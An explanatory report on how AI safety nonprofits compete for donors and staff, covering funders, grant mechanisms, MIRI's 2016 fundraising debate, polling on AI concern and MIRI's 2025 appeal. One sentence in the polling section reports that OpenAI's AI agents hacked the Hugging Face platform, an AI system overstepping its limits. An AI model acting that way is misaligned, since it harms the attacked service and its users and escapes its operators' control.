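# Competition among AI safety organisations for talent and money as public concern about advanced AI grows

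## Who pays for AI safety organisations, and what do they compete for?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Much of the work happens outside the companies that build AI systems, in organisations that are mostly small and nonprofit. They sell little or nothing, so they depend on gifts and grants. Many of them compete for the same donors and the same limited group of potential staff. As the public grows more worried about AI, the number of possible donors may grow too, but it is unclear which organisations would get their money.

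### The organisations

Research organisations produce technical or policy research on AI risk. For example, Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) tests what AI models can do without human help, while the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies might manage the technology. Communicators explain, campaign or lobby to reach the public or politicians. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful models. Training programmes bring new people into the field, as BlueDot Impact has done since 2022.

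### Where the money comes from

Large foundations provide most of the funding. The biggest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy work for other rich people, designing a giving strategy for each client and recommending grants. Longview looks for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year.

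In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and one team chooses the recipients. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a platform where organisations publicly post funding proposals, describes several such funds. One, the Astralis Foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees.

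Governments and companies pay for some AI safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund of over £27 million to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute. Two US agencies offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. Some companies donate resources instead of money. Nvidia, for example, promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million.

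The last kind of income is the public fundraiser, an open appeal with a deadline and a stated target. Small donors usually give to it after reading what is public, without individual attention from the organisation, and some give thousands of dollars. Large donors give hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and usually get a private explanation first. All these people and institutions make up an organisation's donor base.

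For a long time, donors gave AI safety organisations very little money. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and to a small group of private donors. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit with the same concerns. Two years later the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated the whole field's yearly spending at about $9 million. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million in total by 2023.

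Manifund's table of thirteen funders adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are too high because some funders give through others, so the table counts some money twice. Coefficient's share of the 2026 figure also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Even if the true totals are much lower, the field takes in dozens of times what it did in 2017. When total funding grows this fast, an organisation's share can fall while its income rises. "Outcompeted" can therefore mean that a group loses income, loses share of a growing total, or keeps its donors by changing its work.

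### Grants and public appeals

A handful of staff at a foundation decide which organisations to fund, and they can ask for budgets, unpublished plans and a few hours of the director's time. People who read a public appeal each decide whether to give based on what the organisation has chosen to publish, and few of them could check its claims.

Funding sources also differ in who can access them. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered. Anyone can open a public fundraiser, but a group these funders have never heard of may have no way to apply to them.

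Grantmakers vary widely in how quickly they make decisions, according to Manifund's figures. BlueDot, which runs courses and now also makes grants, takes five days on average to decide on sums of up to $20,000. The Transformative AI Fund, which backs individuals and young organisations, quotes six to eight weeks. Coefficient promises an answer within three months in its programme for training, events and other field-building work. A fundraising appeal can bring in money on its first day, but nobody knows the total until it closes, so it is risky to hire staff based on what it might raise.

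The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. It chooses grants by an unusual method called the "S-process", where the S stands for simulation. Several evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications. Each recommender enters a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and gives each one's money to whichever application that person's curves rank highest at that moment (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

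Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and values the first dollar to group B at 6 points. Group A gets the first $80,000. At that point its next dollar is also worth 6 points, so B starts to receive money too. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their curves and run the simulation again. The funders enter similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each recommender directs, and the funders can still change the final amounts. One enthusiastic recommender is enough to win a grant, so a controversial group has a better chance here than it would with a voting committee. *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that opened in 2026 on a similar model, charges funders 5% on top of their grants and passes 2 percentage points of that to the evaluators.

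Grant evaluators have little time, whatever algorithm the funder uses. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025), reports that he spent well over the required hours as an SFF recommender and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. He also expects that the best opportunities that outsiders can easily understand already have funding. If he is right, clear explanation helps organisations win over grantmakers too, and seeking a grant is more like making a public appeal than the private meetings suggest.

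### Matching grants, reserves and runway

A matching grant is money that a large donor promises to pay only in proportion to what others give. Applicants propose the rate under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. At 1x, the funder adds a dollar for every outside dollar, and at 0.25x it adds 25 cents. Applicants who accept a match get extra weight in the S-Process, and those with lower rates get more, because each of the funder's dollars should then draw in more outside money.

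The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers some of its money as matching pledges, which an organisation collects only if it raises donations from other people. Suppose an organisation asks for $35,000 outright and a 2x match on $50,000 of donations, and the fund's S-process awards it $100,000. It receives $35,000 as an ordinary grant and has to raise $32,500 from others to collect the remaining $65,000. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended that year. Matches can be very small. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for research on AI competition, appealed for donations with a 1:1 match of up to $26,000. It had to raise $10,000 to unlock any of the match, and the full match would keep the team going for seven months.

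It is hard to tell how much new money a match attracts. SFF's rules allow it to match gifts that donors had already planned and gifts from people who never heard of the match, so donors would have given some of the matched money anyway.

Organisations value unrestricted funding, which grantmakers often call general support, because they can spend it on anything within their mission. Money for a single project is less useful in a bad year because it cannot cover salaries elsewhere in the organisation. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years.

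An organisation's runway is how long it could operate on its reserves, the money it has saved. A group with $6 million in reserves that spends $4 million a year has a runway of a year and a half. Runway is the simplest measure of organisational security, the ability to survive a loss of income.

A short runway also takes up working time. Mowshowitz, who lives on essentially unconditional support from anonymous donors, argues in the same thezvi post that people who must keep justifying their existence to funders do worse work, because this distracts them and pushes them towards projects that outsiders can judge easily. He bases this on his experience of both sides of the funding process and offers no measurements.

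### Charities and advocacy groups in US law

US tax law sorts most of these nonprofits into two classes, and the class affects who will give to them. Research organisations are usually charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can generally deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must either keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its activity or opt for a cap on lobbying spending, which never exceeds $1 million a year. It may not support or oppose candidates for office.

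A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission. It may also do some election work, if that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, so a $100 gift to it costs the full $100, while the same gift to a charity costs $65 for a donor who saves tax at 35%.

Neither 501(c)(3) public charities nor 501(c)(4) organisations normally have to publish their donors' names. Public charities must report their larger donors to the tax authority in confidence. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) organisations have only had to keep the names in their own records. Election spending can trigger separate disclosure rules.

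Some organisations run both a charity and a separate advocacy organisation. The Center for AI Safety, a charity known for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, has a separate Action Fund for advocacy. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the Action Fund and $289,000 for the charity. Small groups without charitable status often take money through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers it for them.

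### Money and people

An organisation is funding-constrained when it has useful work and suitable people to do it but cannot pay them, and talent-constrained when it has the money but cannot find the people. The terms also apply to a whole field, but which one fits depends on the hiring standard. If organisations raise their standard for researchers, the same field looks shorter of talent and less short of money.

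The balance between available money and good applications also changes over time. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications when he first evaluated for SFF in 2021, but by 2025 he saw more good ones than the fund could support.

In 2026 the field is short of both money for small grants and people who can put large ones to use. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new initiative it houses, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications in one round. Many of the unfunded applications may have been weak, but reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581. In September Coefficient, the largest funder, opened a public search for people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding that starts at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million.

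AI safety organisations need money to hire staff, and their main competitors for staff are AI companies. Campos and Schiff cite the companies' extremely high wages as one reason industry could attract the best people once investment surged after 2022. Nonprofits with money can still grow quickly. BlueDot, which has raised $71 million, went from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. Money can also be used to increase the supply of candidates. BlueDot pays people up to $200,000 to move into full-time work on AI safety or on protection against biological threats.

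Well-known staff in turn attract money. The field grew up without university programmes or standard credentials, as Campos and Schiff point out, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence. A reputation earned elsewhere can take the place of those signs. Coefficient has granted $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is still setting up. But if a well-known researcher leaves an organisation for better pay, some donors may leave too, and the organisation then has less to offer the next candidate.

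## Why did people in 2016 expect better communicators to win the donors?

In December 2016 Girish Sastry warned that MIRI could lose donations to groups that were better at explaining their work. He was commenting in a thread about whether MIRI was a good place to give, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their giving to do as much good as possible. MIRI was then a research organisation in Berkeley with seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million, and it had just missed its fundraising target. Sastry later worked on policy research at OpenAI, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Most of the arguments for and against his view come from the same thread.

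### MIRI's fundraisers in 2015 and 2016

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, according to a 2016 review by Open Philanthropy. In 2013 it turned to mathematical research that few outsiders could judge. Its topics included how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, and how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

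Concern about AI was already spreading when Nate Soares (2015), MIRI's executive director, opened that year's summer fundraiser. He told donors that a safety issue almost invisible a year or two earlier had since drawn a widely endorsed open letter, a donation from Musk, and public warnings from Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak. He set five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and said what MIRI would do at each. At $500,000 it would grow to ten core researchers, and at $6 million it would start a second research team with a different approach. He also promised blog posts every Monday and Friday to answer donors' questions. The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, a record for MIRI but less than half of its $1.5 million middle target.

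MIRI's summer and winter fundraisers brought in about $960,000 in 2015. Other donations added $467,000 and grants $167,000 (MIRI, 2016), so donations supplied about nine-tenths of its income. Some large donors who would normally have offered matching grants gave directly to the summer fundraiser instead, and the average gift of about $2,400 does not show how much small and large donors each contributed.

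In 2016 MIRI tried a single autumn fundraiser so that its staff could spend less time raising money. It had enough money to run for about 14 months and set a basic target of $750,000. By the end of October about 250 donors had given $589,000. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI guessed that many donors were waiting until December. Its records weakly supported this, but it could not rule out a real decline.

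Because of the missing $160,000, MIRI could not afford all the three-month trials it wanted to give potential researchers. Its hiring also depended on how steady its income would be. If total donations stayed about the same each year, even as individual donors came and went, MIRI could quickly spend new donations on salaries. If the total fluctuated, it would need larger reserves before hiring many people. MIRI told readers of its *November 2016 Newsletter* (2016) that it had no official winter fundraiser planned, so it was relying on word of mouth to reach new donors.

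### Open Philanthropy's doubts about the research

In September 2016, shortly before the fundraiser opened, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year and published a long account of why it had not given more. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers and let MIRI stop prioritising fundraising.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper drew praise. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It also doubted that the agenda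 would reduce AI risk as much as other research it could support. It gave the $500,000 partly because it was unsure of this judgement, and partly because MIRI had described the problem of giving AI systems the right values years before most people paid attention to it.

The foundation also criticised MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication, which it thought had made some mainstream AI researchers dismiss the subject, or avoid it for fear of being linked with MIRI.

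MIRI (2016) replied that the criticisms were reasonable in general, but it rated two of the papers more highly than the reviewers did because they had led to a stronger, still unpublished result. It conceded that if the reviewers had missed the papers' importance, its exposition might be weak, or the importance might be hard for anyone to judge from the papers alone. Better writing would fix weak exposition but would help much less if the work was inherently hard to judge. In that case, people reading an online appeal would have little chance of seeing what expert reviewers had missed.

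Despite the cool review, Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation, both included MIRI in the suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy published later in 2016. Beckstead thought MIRI had a larger funding gap than the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Dewey advised donors to judge for themselves and not treat the size of the grant as decisive, because the area was so uncertain.

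### Cotton-Barratt's case for giving to MIRI

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, started the forum thread on 30 November. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained that MIRI's agenda had not convinced him, but neither had anyone else's. Two or three years earlier he had wanted AI safety to become a field that attracted mainstream academics, and MIRI's abstract work was poorly suited to that. Others had since taken on the task. The Future of Life Institute had made research grants, Open Philanthropy had given over $5 million for a new centre at Berkeley, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI were building safety teams.

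He thought this newer work was short of people more than money. MIRI had potential recruits but too little money to employ them. He estimated that this difference made the case for MIRI 5 to 20 times stronger for a donor than for someone deciding where to work, though he was "pretty uncertain" about the number.

Suppose a donor believes that a researcher would do five times as much good at another group as at MIRI. By Cotton-Barratt's estimate, a dollar would still do at least as much good at MIRI as at the other group, and up to four times as much. The donor could therefore think less of MIRI's research and still choose to fund MIRI.

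This reasoning gives an established organisation some protection against better-funded rivals. As the newer groups received more money, donors who compared funding gaps saw more value in giving the next dollar to MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, a former MIRI executive director who had joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, gave to MIRI that year for similar reasons.

Few donors could make the comparison themselves, though. Cotton-Barratt had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years. Other people could rely on his judgement, and MIRI encouraged them to. In *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2016) directed potential donors who wanted an outside perspective to Cotton-Barratt's post.

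Cotton-Barratt gave MIRI's improving clarity as one of his reasons for donating. He also counted it against some of MIRI's ideas that researchers had failed to explain them to him, since natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But he had seen the researchers fail to convey a point and then succeed more than a year later. He had also once thought decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was nearly irrelevant to AI safety, and had come to see how it could matter. He therefore treated a poor explanation as only weak evidence of poor research. He took Open Philanthropy to be more sceptical, and to think that if MIRI could not express the value of its work clearly, there might not be much value in it.

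### The argument that clearer rivals would take the money

Sastry posted his comment on 4 December in reply to Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board who had defended research that is hard to explain. He accepted that her view made sense in an ideal world where donors understood how such research develops. In the real one, he thought, MIRI should put more effort into explanations that people could see. His argument has five steps:

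1. Worries about AI risk become more widely known.
2. More people then consider donating to research on the subject, so the pool of possible donations grows.
3. Extremely large donors probably get better explanations and progress reports from organisations. Everyone else reads what is online, and clear explanations have a strong influence on them. So do other donors, cultural norms and the ideas in circulation around them.
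4. MIRI runs public fundraisers to close gaps in its budget, so it seems to rely on these readers for essential funding.
5. Groups that explain better how their work reduces the risk can therefore take money that MIRI needs.

He thought the same danger applied to talent, but he limited his argument to money. He thought the ideal protection would be enough unrestricted funding to keep MIRI secure forever, even through geopolitical crises and economic downturns. Soares had given Open Philanthropy a more modest figure, saying he would spend no additional time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. Those reserves would be $6 million to $8 million, and MIRI had about $2.5 million.

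Step 2 depends on worried people becoming donors, and Sastry offered no evidence that they would. A person can worry about AI and give nothing, or give to an unrelated cause. Step 4 fitted MIRI's finances better in 2015 than in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy grant and a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson together came to more than the autumn fundraiser raised.

Sastry used the word "out-competed" without saying whether he expected MIRI's income to fall or only its share of donations. Its income would fall only if existing donors left, or if it failed to replace those who stopped giving for ordinary reasons.

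He wrote about groups that were better at explaining how their own work reduced the risk, and did not say that campaigners would win. In 2016, many of the groups receiving new money did research. His argument is easy to extend to communicators, but a campaign can also attract donors who have no interest in research, and their donations take no money away from research organisations.

MIRI's 2015 and 2016 fundraisers fit the argument loosely. It raised a record sum in 2015, when it promised donors two explanatory posts a week, and less in 2016, when it spent less time on fundraising. But it had also cut one of its two yearly appeals and moved the other to the autumn, so comparing the totals does not isolate the effect of explanation.

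### Salamon's defence of research that is hard to explain

Salamon, who had worked at MIRI from 2008 to 2012, stressed that she spoke only for herself. In the thread under Cotton-Barratt's post, she described four stages of research. It begins as an inkling that one researcher cannot put into words. It then becomes a half-verbal intuition that a few officemates, or people with similar prejudices, can share. In the third stage, many people in the field read it and most find it somewhat interesting, though they disagree about its value. In the last stage, it is clear, explicit work that the whole field recognises as valuable. She said that many ideas turn out to be illusory along the way.

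She combined this with Thomas Kuhn's claim in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a young field has no agreed framework, so nobody's work becomes generally accepted. Salamon thought that AI safety was in this state. The work of Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was perhaps the closest to leaving it. She argued that turning a disputed idea into an accepted result takes technical research, and may take years even when the idea is good. If so, hiring better writers would not solve MIRI's problem.

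In a second comment she set out four conditions under which such fields probably develop faster:

- **Free movement of researchers.** Approaches should compete for researchers, who ideally have secure funding that does not depend on one institution. Problems that hold a researcher's interest are often the ones that may lead somewhere, and researchers have the time to form a detailed view of the field.
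- **Security.** Researchers should not have to choose work that others will judge useful enough to keep paying for, because those judgements are unreliable in a young field. Salamon accepted that security may produce more wasted effort in the typical case. She thought it worthwhile because most of the value comes from rare successes.
- **No other contest for money or publicity.** Approaches should compete only through researchers' choices about where to work. Nobody should organise social pressure to override those choices, and funders are less likely than the researcher to have detailed intuitions about a problem.
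- **Varied backgrounds.** The field should include people trained in physics, mathematics and AI, along with some bright recent graduates, so that it does not settle into one way of thinking.

Salamon's conditions are almost the opposite of a public fundraiser, where strangers compare organisations by what they can understand. But somebody must still decide which researchers deserve secure funding, and a donor who cannot judge the research will struggle to judge that too. Salamon also sat on the board of an organisation that would have benefited from such an arrangement. Her reasoning does not depend on that, but an outside donor could fairly want more evidence than the assurance that good work may look obscure for years.

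### Explaining the research, or choosing research that is easy to explain

Cotton-Barratt agreed with most of this but objected to Salamon's remark that attempts to be "clear/explainable/respectable" were less likely to pull research in good directions. He argued that clarity lets others recognise the value of the work and build on it, and that it also helps researchers, who may believe they understand everything until they try to write it down.

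Salamon answered by distinguishing two responses to the pressure for clarity. In Motion A, researchers keep their chosen research and put a decent share of their effort into explaining it and giving it firm foundations. In Motion B, they choose research by how easy it will be to explain. She supported Motion A and called Motion B a mixed bag, because choosing explainable topics helps other researchers build on the results but can steer people away from the problems that seem most central to them. She compared Motion B to pressure not to fail, which makes people work hard to finish a project but can stop them from attempting an ambitious one.

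The two then largely agreed. Salamon withdrew "clear" from her original remark, and Cotton-Barratt, who had defended only clarity, accepted what she said about Motion B. But neither resolved a difficulty that Salamon pointed out. The easiest test for funders is whether the research makes sense to them, and it is hard to reward Motion A this way without also rewarding Motion B.

This difficulty weakens Sastry's advice that MIRI should do more of Motion A. Readers of an appeal may be unable to tell a well-explained hard problem from an easy one, so an organisation could keep its donors by quietly switching to easier problems.

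They still disagreed about MIRI's record. Salamon guessed, from what she saw around the office, that it spent about half of its research effort on clarity. Cotton-Barratt suspected it put too little effort into clarity or used that effort badly. He thought its researchers had not worked hard enough at a skill they could learn, and that they explained new results at the expense of the foundations. He also thought they sometimes tried to persuade readers that their approach was correct instead of showing where it might not apply. If an assumption rested on a "slightly incoherent intuition", he wanted them to say so.

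Another participant in the thread had promised to write up an idea from a MIRI workshop they attended, but could only explain it in conversation at a party. When knowledge spreads mainly through conversation, donors who can meet the researchers have an advantage, and most people who give to a public fundraiser will never meet them.

### Respectability and a growing field

Sastry expected MIRI's potential donors to multiply as concern about AI spread. But that December, Peter McCluskey (2016) wrote in *The AI Safety Landscape* that giving from MIRI's usual sources had stagnated, although it had won the Open Philanthropy grant, which he doubted it could have got earlier. He thought *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had made many people more willing to express concern about AI, because it looked academic enough to cite comfortably. He also thought MIRI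 had become more competent and so should have attracted more donations.

McCluskey's explanation was that MIRI had once benefited from polarisation. When people who feared AI and people who promoted it seemed like two tribes, donors wanted to support their side. The division between them had since blurred, and other organisations were attracting a lot of money. He worried that this pattern would reward charities for presenting themselves as fighting a powerful group, and tempt them into alarmism. If he was right, the communicators who win donors may be those who name an enemy, regardless of how well they explain their work.

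McCluskey's evidence was thin. As evidence of stagnation, he linked to MIRI's November update, which MIRI amended on the day he posted to report that year-end donors had closed the gap. By MIRI's figures, its income excluding the Open Philanthropy grant was then roughly $1.4 million, compared with $1.6 million for all of 2015, so "stagnated" was a fair description. But the new fundraising calendar could explain a weak year as well as polarisation could. The critical review may also have discouraged some donors, or the grant may have made their own gifts seem less necessary.

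In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* (2015), Andrew Critch, a researcher who had recently joined MIRI, argued that it needed to grow along with the field's income. He welcomed the new money but expected academics to fit research they already planned to the descriptions of new grants. AI safety could then become a fad that paid for work that would have happened anyway. He thought MIRI's particular contribution was to look for flaws in proposed solutions and find problems that nobody had noticed. A smaller share of the total was therefore harmful, in his view, even if MIRI's own income held up, because the rest of the money would be less well spent. A year later, Cotton-Barratt was less alarmed by the same trend, and treated MIRI's shrinking share as a reason to give to it.

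### What the arguments predicted

MIRI's finances soon improved. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*), and its public fundraiser that year passed its final target (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*). In February 2018 a commenter named Dunja returned to the forum thread to complain that the larger grant came with a much shorter public explanation. Open Philanthropy had told her that it relied largely on one expert's review and lacked permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. One large donor's private judgement had done more for MIRI's financial security than a public appeal on the scale of 2016's could have.

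One good year does not settle an argument about the effects of spreading concern, which could take much longer to appear. The 2016 arguments lead to different expectations for the years that followed:

- On Sastry's argument, small donors should give more as concern spreads, and the groups with the clearest public explanations should gain share. It would count against him if most of the growth came from large donors who get their explanations in private.
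- Salamon's argument implies that organisations competing for donors will drift towards work that is easy to explain, while those with secure funding can stay with obscure problems for longer. MIRI's own later move into communications is a possible case, if money was the reason for it.
- If McCluskey was right, donations should follow conflict. Groups with a visible opponent should do well, and an organisation's usual donors should lose interest as its concerns become respectable.
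- Cotton-Barratt's reasoning suggests that a shortfall will partly correct itself, because well-informed donors look for good groups that others have passed over. The correction should be weakest for organisations whose donors cannot compare funding gaps and do not know anyone who can.

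## Does rising public concern bring in new donors?

Sastry's argument depends on worried people becoming donors. Americans have grown much more worried about AI since he wrote, and a few organisations have published figures on their donors. The figures show hundreds or low thousands of new donors, while more than half of American adults now tell pollsters they are more concerned than excited about AI.

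### Concern about AI in the polls

Pew Research Center, which has the longest series, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the latest in the series, surveyed 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since.

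Although the overall figure stayed flat, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, by contrast, attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, again most of all among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

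Majorities are larger when polls ask about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults surveyed on 17–23 February 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a late May poll for the *Economist*, majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said "too quickly", according to YouGov (2026). When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question in the autumn, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

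Between the February and autumn polls, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a widely shared warning. But the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly differed between the two polls. The comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the autumn poll chose one of its three answers.

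Support for slowing AI down also predates the recent incidents. In July 2023, 72% of 1,001 voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, commissioned that survey from YouGov, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found, among 2,051 adults surveyed on 16–18 September 2026, that Americans wanted AI to slow down, though very few wanted it to stop completely.

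Wording can change these results greatly. In early 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that advises Democrats, asked Americans two similar questions and reported both results in its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). On AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, while on the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. A fundraiser who cites one poll as proof of a new donor pool could often find another that suggests a much smaller pool.

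### How much the issue matters to people

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about. A person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and not think about it again for a month, so salience is probably a better guide to giving than concern.

AI matters less to voters than most other issues, but its importance to them is rising quickly. In autumn 2026, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy ranked first with 84%. Among Democratic voters, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about four in ten voters said new laws on AI should be among Congress's highest priorities, and eight in ten said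 the same about lowering the cost of living, according to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs*.

Blue Rose, which uses a longer list, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in its March 2026 deck, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. By the autumn AI had reached 22nd, about level with crime, the firm's head, David Shor, said in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi. Shor added that AI's salience had risen as much in the past week as in the whole year before. Mowshowitz linked the jump to Coxon's resignation, which followed weeks of news about the Hugging Face attack. Those events seem to have raised salience a good deal, even though the share of people who think AI is moving too fast was already high and stayed about the same.

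A rise within one week may also fade quickly. These rankings measure what might sway a vote, which is only loosely related to what people donate to. A cause can rank 22nd with the public and still raise a lot of money if a small minority cares intensely. For an organisation the size of MIRI, a few thousand committed donors would be plenty.

### From worry to a gift

Before an AI safety organisation receives anything from a worried person, that person must have heard of the particular risk it works on, think that money could reduce that risk, find the organisation, trust it, and actually donate. Some people drop out at each step, and these losses compound.

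The table gives a hypothetical example. All the percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Newly worried about AI | | 1,000,000 |
| Have heard of the risk the organisation works on | 60% | 600,000 |
| Think a donation could reduce it | 10% | 60,000 |
| Find the organisation | 10% | 6,000 |
| Trust it | 50% | 3,000 |
| Pay | 10% | 300 |

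If each of the 300 gives $500, a million newly worried people produce $150,000, which one large donor could match. If the organisation then becomes easier to find and easier to pay, so that 20% of people instead of 10% get past each of those two steps, it has 1,200 donors and $600,000 with no change in public opinion. If a second million people became worried but cared less, and were half as likely to think that a donation helps and half as likely to pay, they would add only 75 donors, compared with 300 from the first million.

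Sastry's claim about clear explanation concerns the middle of the table, since good explanations could raise the share of people who think money helps and the share who trust the organisation. Publicity mostly affects who hears of the risk and finds the organisation.

The polls suggest that most Americans have already heard of the risk. In Shor's figures, 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% think the same of AI causing widespread job loss within ten years. But people who mainly fear for their jobs may prefer to support a trade union or a politician who promises to protect them. Blue Rose advises that discussion of AI timelines and regulation misses the point for voters, who see AI as part of an economy rigged against them. A research institute that studies how to keep AI systems under control can do little about that complaint.

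Far fewer people may believe that a donation would help, although none of these polls asked about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

Many people also think the government should deal with AI. In a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone who holds that view might vote, write to a representative or give to a political campaign before thinking of a research charity.

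### MIRI's appeal of December 2025

The most detailed public evidence comes from MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. By then MIRI had moved from technical research to mainly warning the public and policymakers, so the fundraiser shows what a well-known communicator can raise. Earlier that year, two of its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI (2025) said when it opened the fundraiser that millions of people had seen one or both of them in interviews and other appearances.

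This was MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019. Its target was $6 million, enough to bring its reserves up to two years' spending, and its stretch target was $10 million. Donors were to supply $4.4 million of the $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar. MIRI warned that it did not know how many former donors would support its new work or how many new donors would appear.

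MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1,802,437. This unlocked the full match and brought the total to about $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. MIRI considers this its strongest fundraising result so far, counting the match.

Of the roughly 350 donors, 195 were new and provided 38% of the money, while 155 were returning and provided 62%. New donors therefore gave about $685,000 of the $1,802,437, or $3,500 each on average, and returning donors gave about $1.12 million, or $7,200 each. The overall average was about $5,150, but only about 50 people gave $5,000 or more, so most gifts were well below the average. MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person, which makes the number of donors slightly too low and the averages slightly too high.

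More than half the donors were new, as one would expect if Sastry's argument is right. But 195 new donors is few compared with the audience: about one in 5,000, even if only one million different people saw the interviews. The total number of donors was also only about a third higher than the 263 who gave to MIRI's summer fundraiser ten years earlier, in 2015, before the bestseller came out and when far fewer people had heard of the risk.

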